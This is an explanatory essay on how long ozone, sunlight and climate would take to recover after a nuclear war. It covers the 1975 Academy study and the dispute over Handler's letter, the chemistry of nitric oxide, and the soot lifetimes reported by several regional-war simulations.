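# Recovery Times After a Nuclear War and the Uncertainty About Long-Term Change

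## What a nuclear war disturbs and what counts as recovery

In 1975 the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency published *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*, a short pamphlet for the general public. It summarised a technical study that the agency had requested from the National Academy of Sciences a year earlier. The study assumed a war with a total explosive force of 10,000 megatons (a megaton, or Mt, is the energy of a million tons of TNT). "Recovery would probably take about 3-10 years," the pamphlet states, though by the Academy's account "long term global changes cannot be completely ruled out."

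The three to ten years in the pamphlet refer to the recovery of ozone, a gas high in the atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The sentence comes straight after an estimate of how much ozone the explosions would destroy, though on its own it looks like a forecast for the world. Elsewhere in the pamphlet, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency gave two more times from the same study: about 20 years for ecosystems to recover from the extra ultraviolet light, and 40 years of raised skin cancer rates. Ozone loss from one war therefore had three timescales, none of which covered cities, farms or governments.

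People confused these outcomes from the start. The National Research Council's *Long-term worldwide effects of multiple nuclear-weapons detonations* (1975) dealt mainly with physical and biological effects in countries far from the explosions. But Philip Handler, the Academy's president, wrote in his covering letter that the principal question was whether the biosphere and the human species would survive, and answered that they would. The Federation of American Scientists (1975), which had an interest in arms control, complained in its newsletter that the study had not really reached that conclusion. At the press conference, the agency's own officials instead stressed the "magnitude of our ignorance". Whether the species survives, whether the ozone returns and whether a society rebuilds are separate questions, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

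### From the explosion to the harvest

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, traces the damage step by step but leaves out the health effects of radioactivity. A weapon that explodes in the lower atmosphere releases about 50% of its energy as a blast wave, 35% as heat and 15% as radiation. The blast knocks down buildings. The heat can ignite material many kilometres away, and the wrecked buildings start further fires. If the weapon explodes close to the ground, the fireball also draws up soil and rubble, which become radioactive. Much of this comes down within a day as local fallout, but the finest particles stay up longer and spread much farther.

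Global damage depends mostly on what reaches the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where rain does not wash particles out. A fireball heats the air so strongly that nitrogen and oxygen combine into nitrogen oxides, and the cloud from a powerful weapon carries these into the stratosphere, where they destroy ozone. People worried most about this route in 1975. Smoke from the fires can also reach the stratosphere because it contains black carbon, or soot, which absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, making it rise further. This process is called self-lofting. Smoke lasts days or weeks in the lower atmosphere but can last years in the stratosphere. Scientists began studying the smoke problem seriously only in 1982, when the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated how much smoke a large war would produce. The phrase "nuclear winter" dates from the studies that followed.

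The smoke dims the sun. Land cools quickly and the ocean more slowly, and rainfall changes within about two weeks. Crops get less light, less warmth and in many places less water. Disrupted trade spreads the harm to countries where the weather alone would have been bearable. As early as 1975, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned that poor countries relied on imports of food, fertiliser and farm machinery, and that after a war the industrial powers would be competing for the same goods.

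Uncertainty grows with each link in this chain, as the National Academies committee stressed. An estimate of when harvests recover is therefore subject to uncertainty about targets, fires, smoke and climate, as well as farming. The worst uncertainty comes early in the chain, in how much soot reaches the upper air. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) found that researchers largely agreed that a great deal of soot there would cool the whole planet, but disagreed over whether that much would get there. For an exchange of about a hundred small weapons between India and Pakistan, one group of atmospheric scientists assumed 5 million metric tons of soot in the upper air. A group at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled a comparable attack with the fuel of an American suburb and got less than a quarter of a million tons above 12 kilometres. Because these soot figures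 differ by a factor of twenty, the precision of an exact recovery time applies only to the model, not to an actual war.

### The wars that analysts assume

Four kinds of war turn up again and again in the literature. The unit for smoke is the teragram (Tg), a million metric tons.

- **One weapon.** A country explodes a single warhead to show that it is willing to use more. In the National Academies' version it has a force of 20 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), about that of the Hiroshima or Nagasaki bomb, and explodes away from any city.
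- **The 5 Tg war.** India and Pakistan each explode 50 Hiroshima-size weapons over cities, and the fires put 5 Tg of black carbon into the upper air.
- **The 150 Tg war.** The United States and Russia fight with thousands of weapons, in the usual version about 4,400 of 100 kilotons each, and the fires put 150 Tg of black carbon into the upper air.
- **The 10,000 Mt wars of the 1970s.** The United States and the Soviet Union explode up to 5,500 very powerful weapons, about half of what they have. Analysts worried about ozone, dust and fallout, and paid little attention to smoke.

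Total explosive force is a poor guide to which nuclear wars would be most severe. The 150 Tg war involves about 440 Mt, less than a twentieth of what the Academy assumed in 1975, yet by modern estimates it would block sunlight for years because the weapons hit places full of flammable material. Estimates made for a war defined by its megatons of explosive force therefore cannot simply be applied to one defined by its teragrams of soot.

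The world's stock of nuclear weapons has also changed, from about 48,000 in 1975 to 65,000 in 1985 and 12,500 in 2023, according to the National Academies committee. The committee's largest scenario uses 2,000 warheads. The committee did not estimate the likelihood of any of its scenarios or calculate their effects on the climate.

### Four choices inside every recovery time

A recovery time is the time from the war until a quantity returns to within a set distance of a baseline. Whether or not a source says so, its figure depends on which quantity it uses, which baseline, how close to the baseline counts as recovery, and when the time is measured from.

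An invented economy makes the point. Before the war it produces 100 units a year and grows by 2% a year. The war cuts output to about 74, after which the economy grows by 3% a year, faster than before because rebuilding is quick work compared with inventing new things. It is back at 100 after 10 years. By then, however, it would have been producing about 122 had there been no war. The two paths meet only after 30 years, at about 181 units. Suppose also that the war kills a fifth of the population and that numbers otherwise stay flat. The same economy then has at least five recovery times:

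| What has to happen | Years after the war |
|---|---|
| Output per survivor regains its pre-war level | 2.5 |
| Total output regains its pre-war level | 10 |
| Total output comes within 10% of the no-war path | 19 |
| Total output comes within 5% of the no-war path | 25 |
| Total output reaches the no-war path | 30 |

All five figures are correct. The first, output per survivor, recovers so soon mainly because fewer people are left to share the output. An optimist and a pessimist could quote recovery times from this table that differ by a factor of twelve without disagreeing about the facts.

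The point from which recovery is measured matters because conditions tend to keep getting worse after the fighting stops. This was one of the main findings of *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress. In a simulated US-Russian war described in Nautilus' *What Nuclear War Means for the Ocean*, the sea surface doesn't reach its coldest until three to four years after the last detonation. An analyst who starts counting at the coldest point leaves those years out of the recovery time. Those years probably matter most to people trying to get enough food, which is a good reason to count from the war.

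### How a disturbance fades

In some cases the disturbance shrinks by the same fraction every year. Smoke in the stratosphere comes fairly close to this once it has spread out, because the amount that leaves in a year depends on the amount still there. If the disturbance is x0 at the start, then after a time t it is

x(t) = x0·exp(−t/τ)

Here τ (the Greek letter tau) is the e-folding time, in which the disturbance falls to about 37% of its starting value. To find when it has fallen to a fraction f, put f·x0 in place of x(t), cancel x0 and take logarithms:

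t = τ·ln(1/f)

With an e-folding time of 5 years, chosen only for easy arithmetic, half the disturbance is gone after 3.5 years, 90% after 11.5 years and 99% after 23 years. It never quite reaches zero, so the time until the smoke is "gone" depends on the threshold chosen. Lowering that threshold from 10% to 1% of the initial amount doubles the time for the same smoke.

The formula also shows why a much bigger war need not mean a much longer wait. Suppose that half a teragram of smoke is too little to matter. With the same 5-year e-folding time, 5 Tg takes 11.5 years to fall to that level and 150 Tg takes 28.5 years, so thirty times the smoke takes about two and a half times as long. This holds only if τ is the same for both wars, and τ may differ if there is enough soot to heat the stratosphere and change its winds.

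### Slow, different or gone for good

"Long-term change" can mean three things. First, a system may be recovering slowly. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that buildings destroyed by a blast in seconds might take years or decades to replace, and that the dead might take several generations to replace demographically. Second, a system may settle into a different working state, as when a forest burns and grassland replaces it. Third, something may be lost permanently, such as a species that goes extinct. For humans, the 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* treats direct extinction through nuclear war as unlikely. The Office of Technology Assessment thought some political and social changes would probably be irreversible too, though this is harder to test because societies never return exactly to an earlier state, even in peacetime.

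A system can stay disturbed after the cause has gone. The ocean stores cold, because surface water that cools and sinks is beyond the reach of sunlight and warms again only as slow currents mix it with other water. Feedback can also prolong the cooling. Sea ice reflects sunlight that open water would absorb, so ice that spreads during the dark years helps keep the region cold after the sky clears. Sometimes the things needed for recovery are missing, such as seed stocks, breeding animals, or people who know how to run a refinery. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that even a few million survivors could sustain a fairly modern economy in favourable circumstances if they could organise themselves, which is far from certain.

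Hysteresis is a system's failure to return to its old state when the force that moved it is removed. *A new ocean state after nuclear war* (Harrison, Rohr and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to the ocean after simulated wars. It describes a sudden cooling followed by a long recovery, which in the 150 Tg case takes decades at the surface and centuries at depth. Strictly speaking, a system that recovers slowly does not show hysteresis, because it eventually returns to its old state. Whether the ocean is recovering slowly or has changed state depends on what it would do given unlimited time, and nobody can run a model for that long.

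Jehn (2026) notes in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* that most simulations of nuclear winter end after 15 to 20 years because large climate models need a lot of computing power. By the decay formula, a disturbance with an e-folding time of 100 years would have shrunk by only 18% after 20 years, so it would be hard to tell from a permanent change on a graph that stops there.

The Academy's scientists knew even less in 1975. They expected the effects on climate to stay within normal variability, as Spencer Weart recounts in the American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022), but admitted that they knew too little about climate to exclude something more dramatic. Four years later the Office of Technology Assessment said that irreversible damage was possible, but that nobody understood the physical and biological processes well enough to explain how it would happen, so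 nobody could estimate its probability or size. The pamphlet's phrase "cannot be completely ruled out" was closer to an admission that the scientists could not estimate the chance than to a claim that it was small.

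## The 1975 estimate: ozone back in three to ten years

The worry about ozone began with aircraft. In 1970 a study of a planned fleet of supersonic airliners estimated that their exhaust would add between 7 and 70 parts per billion of nitrogen oxides to the stratosphere, and concluded that this amount "may be neglected". The chemist Harold Johnston replied in *Catalytic Reduction of Stratospheric Ozone by Nitrogen Oxides* that small quantities could still do great damage, because a single molecule of nitric oxide can destroy many ozone molecules in turn.

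Nuclear explosions make the same gases. Martin, who traced the politics of research on nuclear war and the atmosphere, found it ironic that scientists first studied how past bomb tests had affected ozone in order to show that the aircraft would be harmless. The National Academies' *Evolution of Knowledge About Long-Term Nuclear Effects* credits Foley and Ruderman with pointing out in 1973 that fireballs from megaton-size weapons would carry nitrogen oxides into the stratosphere. A year later Hampson suggested that a full-scale war could remove nearly all the ozone, perhaps exposing the Earth to strong ultraviolet light for a year or more. The Academy's 1975 study was largely an attempt to find out how much of this was right.

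### From the fireball to the ozone layer

Nitrogen and oxygen make up nearly all of the air, and at ordinary temperatures they do not react with each other. Above about 2,000 kelvin (roughly 1,700°C) they combine into nitric oxide, which also splits up again. The hotter the air, the more nitric oxide it contains. If the air cooled slowly, nearly all the nitric oxide would turn back into nitrogen and oxygen, but air heated by a nuclear explosion cools too fast for this, within seconds or less. According to *Chemistry*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1985 report on the atmospheric effects of nuclear war, the reaction effectively stops between 1,700 and 2,500 kelvin, when nitric oxide makes up 0.3% to 2% of the air.

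The 1975 pamphlet put the yield at up to 5,000 tons of nitric oxide per megaton. This number comes entirely from theory. The shock wave alone should make about 0.8 × 10³² molecules per megaton. The fireball might then draw in the same air and reheat it, which could cut the total to 0.4 × 10³², or it might break through into fresh air and raise the total to as much as 1.5 × 10³². The 1985 committee thought both extremes very unlikely and chose 10³² molecules, which weigh about 5,000 tons. Nobody had checked the figure by experiment. In the one relevant measurement, researchers inferred from samples of stratospheric air that a 4-Mt Chinese test in 1976 had produced about ten times as much nitric oxide as the theory predicted. The committee could not explain the discrepancy.

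Nitric oxide does little harm to the ozone layer unless it reaches the stratosphere, because rain quickly washes it out of the lower atmosphere. How high it rises depends on the size of the weapon. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the stratosphere begins about 7 miles (11 km) up, and the cloud from a weapon of a few kilotons stays below it. Above 30 kilotons, part of the cloud enters the stratosphere, and at 2 to 5 megatons or more, virtually all of it does.

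In the stratosphere, nitric oxide (NO) destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

First, nitric oxide takes an oxygen atom from ozone, leaving nitrogen dioxide and ordinary oxygen. The nitrogen dioxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom that could otherwise have formed new ozone. This produces more ordinary oxygen and restores the nitric oxide, which can react again. Nitric oxide is therefore a catalyst, which Cicerone defines in *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion* as a substance that drives a reaction without being consumed in it. The second step limits the cycle's overall rate and runs faster at higher altitudes. Above about 23 km, this cycle is the main natural cause of ozone destruction at middle latitudes.

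Nitric oxide from a nuclear war could destroy half or more of the ozone only if each molecule went through the catalytic cycle many times. A war of 10,000 Mt would make about 10³⁶ molecules of nitric oxide. The ozone layer contains about 4 × 10³⁷ molecules of ozone, roughly forty times as many, calculated from quantities given in *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues, 1986). If each molecule of nitric oxide destroyed only one molecule of ozone, the war would remove about 2% of the world's ozone, or less than 5% of the northern hemisphere's if all the nitric oxide stayed there.

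That is possible because the stratosphere naturally contains so little nitrogen oxide. Pittock and colleagues estimated that 400 to 900 Mt of explosions would double the existing amount. At that rate, 10,000 Mt would add 11 to 25 times the normal amount, if all of the nitrogen oxide reached the stratosphere.

The chemistry also explains why recovery takes years. By the agency's figure, sunlight makes about 4,500 tons of ozone a second, enough to equal the whole layer, a little over 3 billion tons, roughly every nine days. This is an average. Low in the stratosphere, where less of the necessary ultraviolet light penetrates, the supply depends more on slow movements of air. Normally, chemical reactions destroy ozone about as fast as sunlight makes it. Extra nitric oxide speeds up the destruction, so ozone settles at a lower level and stays low for as long as the extra nitric oxide remains.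 The reaction does not use up the nitric oxide, so most of it has to leave with air that sinks into the lower atmosphere, where rain can remove it. Estimates of ozone's recovery time therefore depend mainly on how long nitrogen oxides take to leave the stratosphere.

### Thirty to seventy percent

The Academy concluded that a 10,000-Mt war, which it assumed would take place in the northern hemisphere, might destroy as much as 30% to 70% of the ozone there and as much as 20% to 40% in the southern hemisphere. The agency gave the recovery time of "about 3-10 years" for losses of this size.

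The Academy expected people in temperate countries to suffer incapacitating sunburn during those years, and people farther north to go snow-blind. It also thought that the loss of ozone might cool the Earth's surface, by anything from a negligible amount to a few degrees. It noted that a cooling of just 1°C would end commercial wheat growing in Canada, so the world could lose a major grain exporter before the ozone recovered.

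The study's longer recovery times apply to the effects of the ozone loss rather than to the ozone itself. The 20 years for ecosystems covers only the damage that ultraviolet light does to plants, insects, bacteria and other life, and the agency added that places near the fighting might not have recovered by then from radioactivity and other harm. The Academy expected skin cancer rates to be 3% to 30% higher for 40 years in the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere, a tenfold range that indicates how little anyone knew. The increase would outlast the ozone loss because skin cancer takes years to develop, so people burned while the ozone was thin would still be developing tumours long after it had returned.

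The agency did not define recovery, so ozone could have counted as "back" at 90% of its normal level or at 99%. It also did not say whether the seven-year spread came from uncertainty about the chemistry, the size of the loss or the threshold for recovery.

### Assumptions behind the short figure

Large weapons did much of the damage in the 1975 calculation. The Academy assumed a war with 5,000 explosions of 1 Mt and 500 of 10 Mt, so the 10 Mt weapons supplied half the explosive force although they were fewer than a tenth of the total. Their clouds would also rise highest, to where the ozone is thickest and the catalytic cycle runs fastest. If the same 10,000 Mt had been divided among small warheads, much of the nitric oxide would not have reached the ozone layer.

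Pittock and colleagues explain that ozone assessments usually relied on models with only one dimension, height. These treat a hemisphere, or the whole globe, as a single column of air in which gases spread sideways instantly and move up and down at set rates. Such models are useful for comparing chemical reactions and estimating the rough size of an effect, but they cannot show how much nitric oxide crosses the equator, so the estimate for the southern hemisphere must have needed some further assumption. Later work pointed to a smaller southern loss. In a three-dimensional simulation from 1978, the share of a gas released at northern mid-latitudes that was in the southern hemisphere peaked at less than 10%, about nine months after release. In 1982, Crutzen and Birks put the southern ozone loss at around 15%, below the bottom of the Academy's range.

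The model's rates of vertical transport came from the undisturbed atmosphere. These rates strongly affect the recovery time because they determine how fast nitric oxide leaves the stratosphere. If a war changed the stratosphere's circulation, ozone would recover at a different speed than the model predicted, even if every chemical reaction in the model were right.

The Academy left out smoke, the most obvious way a nuclear war could change the climate, because analysts still thought of fire only as something that burns targets. It did consider dust. If half the weapons exploded at ground level, they would throw up about 25 billion cubic metres of rock and soil, roughly twice what Krakatoa blasted loose in 1883. Since no eruption had caused a worldwide catastrophe, the agency doubted that dust alone would change the climate much. That was a reasonable inference about dust, but it was little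 guide to the effects of soot, which absorbs far more sunlight.

Finally, the estimate of three to ten years assumes that nothing else is going wrong. The National Research Council study covered climate, wild ecosystems, farming, aquatic life and human heredity, but the agency acknowledged that it had "considered separately" the different kinds of damage. It did not know, for example, whether fallout and ultraviolet light together would make people, animals and crops more prone to disease than either would alone. This may not matter much for ozone, since a failed harvest would not slow its recovery. It matters more for the 20-year estimate for ecosystems, because a forest would have to cope with radiation, cold and ultraviolet light at once.

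### Why the Academy would not rule out permanent change

The agency had a historical reason for caution because nuclear weapons had repeatedly surprised the people who built them. The Castle/Bravo test of 1954 was expected to release 8 Mt but released 15, and its fallout contaminated 7,000 square miles of the Pacific. Other tests unexpectedly blacked out radio communications and damaged electrical equipment. Even the threat to ozone had come to light through a dispute about airliners. This history suggests that a list of known effects drawn up in 1975 was probably incomplete, though it does not prove that there were more surprises to come, let alone a permanent one.

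One of these surprises bears directly on recovery times. In 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-Mt weapon 250 miles above the Pacific and created an artificial belt of charged particles around the Earth. After a year 98% of the particles had gone. If the belt had kept shrinking at that rate, less than one part in ten billion would have remained after six years, yet traces were still detectable after six or seven. Evidently some of the particles were leaving much more slowly than the rest, so a recovery time calculated from the first year alone would have been too short.

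In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment took up the Academy's caveat under the heading "Incalculable Effects". It argued that fairly small environmental changes could cut food production sharply, and that farmers would find it hard to adapt if many of the world's agricultural experts had died in the war. This is a better argument than saying that anything might happen, because it is based on specific vulnerabilities. Crops are suited to a narrow range of conditions, and the war might destroy expertise that people would need to recover. But the argument still includes no mechanism that would make the damage permanent.

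The Office of Technology Assessment added two possibilities. Mutations in surviving plants and animals might alter ecosystems, though it thought this unlikely. The shock of the war might also change how people behave, so much that survivors blamed science for the disaster and set out to destroy scientific knowledge. The Office took that idea from science fiction, but noted that archaeologists know of advanced civilisations that stopped functioning after a shattering experience, although their people lived on. It judged that the Academy's conclusions about long-term harm, apart from the passages on ozone, still held four years later.

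### The quarrel over Philip Handler's letter

The Academy released its study in early October 1975 with a press statement that opened by saying mankind would "probably" survive a nuclear war. Puzzled reporters called the Federation of American Scientists. *How One Decision Maker Triggered the End of the World* (1975), an issue of the federation's newsletter, the F.A.S. Public Interest Report, gives the fullest account of what followed. The account is hostile and quotes only scraps of the covering letter in which Handler answered yes to the question of survival.

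Handler did qualify his answer. He pointed out that the study had not looked at political, economic and social effects. He also warned distant countries not to take the result so seriously that they started a third world war in the hope of ruling what was left. He had some grounds for answering yes. People had speculated for years that fallout from a large war would kill everything on Earth, and the agency's own pamphlet dismissed that idea as far-fetched. It is a real finding that the known physical effects would probably not exterminate the species, but it doesn't make the war tolerable.

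The federation objected that no study could be sure about survival, because nobody could list all the ways a war might do harm. It also saw no use in telling governments that mankind "might" survive. The newsletter opened with a fictional history of a nuclear war in which the Academy's study proves "a bit optimistic" after ten or twenty unforeseen mechanisms turn out to be disastrous. The federation also complained about procedure. Handler called the letter a personal one at the press conference, but the Academy had bound it into the report, where it was the only part a layman could understand. Handler had himself tightened the scientific review of Academy reports, yet apparently nobody reviewed the covering letters.

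The agency had commissioned the study, and the federation had telephoned to warn it that the release was about to have the opposite of its intended effect. At the press conference, agency officials argued that "ecological backlash" would itself deter a superpower from attacking. Fred Iklé, the agency's director, also argued in the pamphlet's foreword that a massive attack might seriously harm the attacker's own country even if the victim never fired back, and that the remaining uncertainties were a further reason not to use the weapons. The federation, though an ally here, disagreed. It replied that for a superpower facing attack, the environmental harm from its own weapons would be trivial compared with the harm from the enemy's.

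Much of this disagreement was about how to treat a danger that nobody could quantify. Handler gave a best judgment and listed what it left out. The agency and the federation thought the omissions were too important for any such judgment to be useful. The critics seem to have had the stronger argument here, since within seven years scientists had identified smoke as a major danger that the study had missed, though later work has not shown Handler's yes to be wrong either. The agency's argument about deterrence had a different weakness, because it depended on a large ozone loss and the estimate of that loss soon began to change.

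### Smaller warheads and new chemistry

By 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that a nuclear war would seriously damage the ozone layer, because research since 1975 had changed the chemistry in the models and because there were fewer of the very powerful weapons whose clouds reach the upper stratosphere. The superpowers were replacing single large warheads with MIRVs, missiles that carry several smaller warheads to separate targets. On the evidence of early 1979, the office thought depletion unlikely unless nitrogen oxides reached 24 km or higher. That would take 1,000 or more explosions of substantially more than 1 Mt each, or possibly explosions set off at high altitude.

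Even the Academy's 1975 war would not have met that standard, because only 500 of its weapons were much larger than 1 Mt. But the Office of Technology Assessment also warned that the theory would probably change again, and that data from past nuclear tests were not good enough to validate any of the models. The estimate rose again in 1982, when researchers ran the same 1975 war through a newer model and got an ozone loss of 65% at 45° north, close to the top of the Academy's original range.

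The trend towards smaller weapons was a sturdier reason for optimism, as the estimates collected by the National Academies committee of 1985 show:

| Weapons in the war | Total force (Mt) | Peak ozone loss |
|---|---|---|
| The 1975 war: 5,000 of 1 Mt and 500 of 10 Mt | 10,000 | 65% (at 45° north) |
| US and Soviet strategic weapons above 0.8 Mt only | 5,670 | 42% |
| US and Soviet strategic weapons of 0.8 Mt or less only | 4,930 | 16% |
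| The 1985 baseline: none above 1.5 Mt | 6,500 | 17% |
| The 1985 baseline plus 100 of 20 Mt | 8,500 | 43% |
| Crutzen and Birks's main 1982 war | 5,740 | about 0 |

The second and third wars differ by only 15% in total force, but the one fought with large weapons destroys more than two and a half times as much ozone. Adding a hundred 20-Mt bombs to the 1985 baseline has a similar effect. They raise the total force by less than a third but put nitrogen oxides as high as 37 km, while the baseline weapons put them only as high as about 19 km, below the densest ozone at about 25 km. In the last war in the table, most of the nitric oxide stays below 12 km, where it takes part in the smog-forming reactions that create ozone.

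According to Martin, the case for massive ozone destruction had "largely evaporated" by 1981, when the journalist Jonathan Schell argued in *The New Yorker* that a nuclear war could cause human extinction, chiefly by destroying the ozone layer. This seems a fair judgment on Schell's argument, but it goes too far if it means that the danger had disappeared. An average ozone loss of 17% over the northern hemisphere would let through a lot more ultraviolet light, and the 43% loss in the larger 1985 scenario is within the range the Academy gave in 1975.

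For the baseline war, the 1985 committee estimated that ozone loss would peak at 17% after one year and fall to half that in year 3. The peak is delayed because the nitrogen oxides start out low in the stratosphere and take time to rise to where they destroy the most ozone. In the larger war, the big bombs put nitrogen oxides directly into the thickest ozone, so the loss peaks after only eight months. It falls to half its peak after 4 years.

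These figures allow a rough check on the 1975 estimate of three to ten years. The check assumes that the loss keeps halving at the same pace after the peak, which is a simplification because ozone does not respond in strict proportion to nitric oxide. In the baseline war, ozone would then be within 5% of normal after about four and a half years and within 1% after about nine, which fits the 1975 range well. In the war with the hundred large bombs, which the committee considered somewhat similar in its results to the 1975 study, ozone would take about 11 years to get within 5% and 19 to get within 1%. After ten years, about 6% would still be missing. So for a war like the one the Academy had in mind, "recovery" in ten years probably means that most of the ozone is back. The remaining loss still matters to health, because even a slight depletion can raise the rate of skin cancer, as the Office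 of Technology Assessment pointed out.

The 1985 calculation still used a one-dimensional model and the winds of an undisturbed stratosphere. By then the committee knew that smoke and dust could change how the stratosphere circulates. It kept the normal circulation because it had "no sound qualitative notions" of what would replace it.

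## How long smoke from a regional war would block sunlight

In their 1982 paper, Crutzen and Birks expected almost no ozone loss from their main war scenario, but they warned that smoke from burning forests, oil and cities could darken the sky at noon. A year later, Richard Turco and colleagues calculated that smoke and dust from a large war could keep the interiors of continents below freezing for months. In these early calculations, most of the smoke was gone within about a year. Mills, Toon and colleagues (2014) explain in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* that the early models could not represent how smoke would rise into the stratosphere.

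In 1985 Malone and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated self-lofting, the rise of sooty air that sunlight has heated, and found that it kept smoke aloft for longer. Another two decades passed before climate models could follow the smoke to great heights for years at a time. In 2007 Alan Robock of Rutgers University and colleagues used such a model to simulate the 5 Tg war between India and Pakistan. In their simulation, nearly all the soot reached the stratosphere, and its e-folding time was six years. Several groups have since put the same 5 Tg into other models, so this war is the best one for comparing estimates of how long smoke lasts.

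### How soot rises and what brings it down

Mills and colleagues started their simulation with 5 Tg of black carbon spread over India and Pakistan, roughly 9 to 14 km up. The soot began to rise as sunlight heated it, but more than a quarter of it fell in the first four months, mostly in rain during the first few weeks. The rest kept rising, and within a month the air richest in soot was 50 to 60 km up, at the top of the stratosphere.

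Rain cannot reach soot at that height, so most of it has to come down with the air. Stratospheric air rises in the tropics, drifts towards the poles and sinks back into the lower atmosphere at middle and high latitudes. The National Academies committee says one full circuit takes about three years. Soot that starts higher has farther to travel and stays longer.

Gravity alone would take much longer to clear the smoke. In calm air at ground-level pressure, a particle 0.1 micrometres across (a ten-thousandth of a millimetre) falls 8 cm in a day, while one 10 micrometres across falls about 270 metres. Particles fall faster in thin air, but in the lower stratosphere the motion of the air still affects how particles smaller than a micrometre move more than their weight does.

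Soot particles can collide and stick together, however, and bigger particles fall faster. Mills and colleagues left this process out and gave every particle a radius of 0.05 micrometres. They reasoned that soot clumps into loose chains and sheets, which air resistance slows more than a solid ball of the same mass. When they doubled the radius used to calculate settling, the e-folding time dropped only from 8.7 to 8.4 years. But the National Academies committee cites measurements in which branched clumps generally fell much faster than the standard formula for a solid sphere predicts.

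Particles in real smoke do seem to clump together. *Wildfire smoke lofted miles high could have an unexpected effect*, a news report on Space.com, describes a NASA flight through a New Mexico wildfire plume in June 2022, five days after the fire began. The particles were about 0.5 micrometres wide, twice as wide as typical wildfire particles lower down and five times as wide as those Mills and colleagues assumed. Yaowei Li, who led the research, said that air at that height mixes slowly, so the smoke stays concentrated and its particles collide more often. At ground-level pressure, a sphere of this size would fall about a metre a day, about twelve times as fast as a 0.1-micrometre particle.

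### From two years to nearly nine

By the decay formula, 5% of the soot is left after about three e-folding times. The published simulations of the 5 Tg war then give very different waits:

| Simulation | E-folding time (years) | Years until 5% is left |
|---|---|---|
| Wagman and colleagues, 2020 | 2–3 | 6–9 |
| Stenke and colleagues, 2013 | 4–4.6 | 12–14 |
| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | 6 | 18 |
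| Mills and colleagues, 2008 | about 6.5 | about 19 |
| Mills and colleagues, 2014 | 8.7 | 26 |

The middle of Wagman's range is 2.5 years, which gives a wait of 7.5 years. All of these simulations start with the same amount of soot, so the spread in the last column does not come from differences in how many weapons explode or how well cities burn.

The calculation probably overstates some of the waits, because in at least two of the models the soot disappeared faster as time went on. With an e-folding time of six years, 5 Tg should shrink to about 0.9 Tg in a decade, but Robock's model had only 0.54 Tg left. In Stenke's model, about 3 Tg remained after the early rain. That should have fallen to about 0.3 Tg after ten years, but the model had only 0.07 to 0.14 Tg. The 2014 simulation by Mills and colleagues stayed close to the formula, with 1.1 Tg left after a decade, so the gap between the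 models is wider than their e-folding times suggest.

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from differences in how high the soot climbs. The 2014 model extended to about 140 km and divided the air into 66 layers. Robock's model had 23 layers and Stenke's had 39, and both stopped at about 80 km. The soot rose considerably higher in the 2014 model than in Robock's, reaching heights where removal is slowest. It also heated the stratosphere and cooled the ground, which weakened the circulation that carries air back down and so slowed the soot's removal further. This slowdown would not occur in an undisturbed stratosphere, so volcanic haze is a poor guide to how long a large mass of soot would last. Mills and colleagues give a lifetime of one year for haze from typical eruptions, and the National Academies committee gives about two years for haze from tropical ones.

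Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, found a short soot lifetime using a Canadian climate model whose top lies just under 50 km. They simulated somewhat larger wars, which produced 12 to 24 Tg of soot. More than two-thirds of the soot never rose above about 15 km and was gone within the first year. After the amount of soot above that height peaked, it declined with an e-folding time of 3 years 3 months to 3 years 8 months. Doubling the soot from 12 to 24 Tg put 2.6 times as much into the long-lived upper layer, because denser smoke heats the air more, which lifts the smoke more effectively. A lifetime calculated for one size of war therefore does not apply exactly to another.

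Rain at the start also matters, though mainly by changing how much soot is left to decay. Mills and colleagues assumed that soot takes up water as soon as it leaves the fire, and rain removed 28% of it in their simulations. Robock and colleagues assumed that fresh soot repels water and becomes wettable over about a day. By then much of it is beyond the reach of rain, so rain removed almost none in their simulations.

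It is unclear which lifetime is most accurate. The National Academies committee notes that the type of model Mills and colleagues used, when tested on the normal stratosphere, moves air through many regions faster than observations suggest. This is evidence that the 8.7-year lifetime is not just a result of the model moving air too slowly. But the simulation assumed that the smoke was pure black carbon. Real smoke contains other carbon compounds that absorb less sunlight, so it would probably rise more slowly, stop at a lower altitude and come back down sooner. On balance, the longest estimate seems to fit pure soot better than smoke from a city.

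### A few per cent less sunlight

For up to about 5 Tg of soot, models differ much less on how much sunlight a given amount blocks than on how long it stays in the atmosphere. The National Academies committee compared published simulations and found that, in the second year after the war, each teragram of black carbon reduces average global sunlight at the ground by about 2.7 watts per square metre. The ground normally receives about 184 watts per square metre.

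If 3.6 Tg of smoke survives the early rain, as in the 2014 simulation, about 3 Tg remains halfway through the second year with an e-folding time of 8.7 years, and about 2 Tg with one of 2.5 years. The loss of sunlight at that point is about 4.4% with the longer lifetime and 2.9% with the shorter one. After ten years, it is about 1.7% and 0.1%, respectively. The choice of model therefore makes only a modest difference to the worst years, but the world is still noticeably dimmer a decade later only with the longer lifetime.

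In the first year, the dimming would mostly affect the northern hemisphere. Soot over the middle and high latitudes of the southern hemisphere would peak about two years after the war, and after two to three years both hemispheres would lose about the same amount of light. By then the smoke would be thinnest over the equator and thickest between 50° and 70° latitude in both hemispheres.

Losing a few per cent of sunlight is enough to change the climate because the loss continues day after day. In Robock's simulation, the world's average temperature fell by 1.25°C for three to four years and stayed more than 0.5°C below normal for a decade. Cooling of that size would, within a few years, more than reverse the roughly 1°C of warming since 1980. The National Academies committee reported that global cooling would peak two to four years after the war, when land would have cooled two to four times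 as much as the ocean. Mills and colleagues calculated that average temperatures would be the coldest in the last thousand years. In their model, the cooling lasted for more than 25 years, partly because a chilled ocean is slow to warm up again, so temperature needs a separate recovery time from sunlight.

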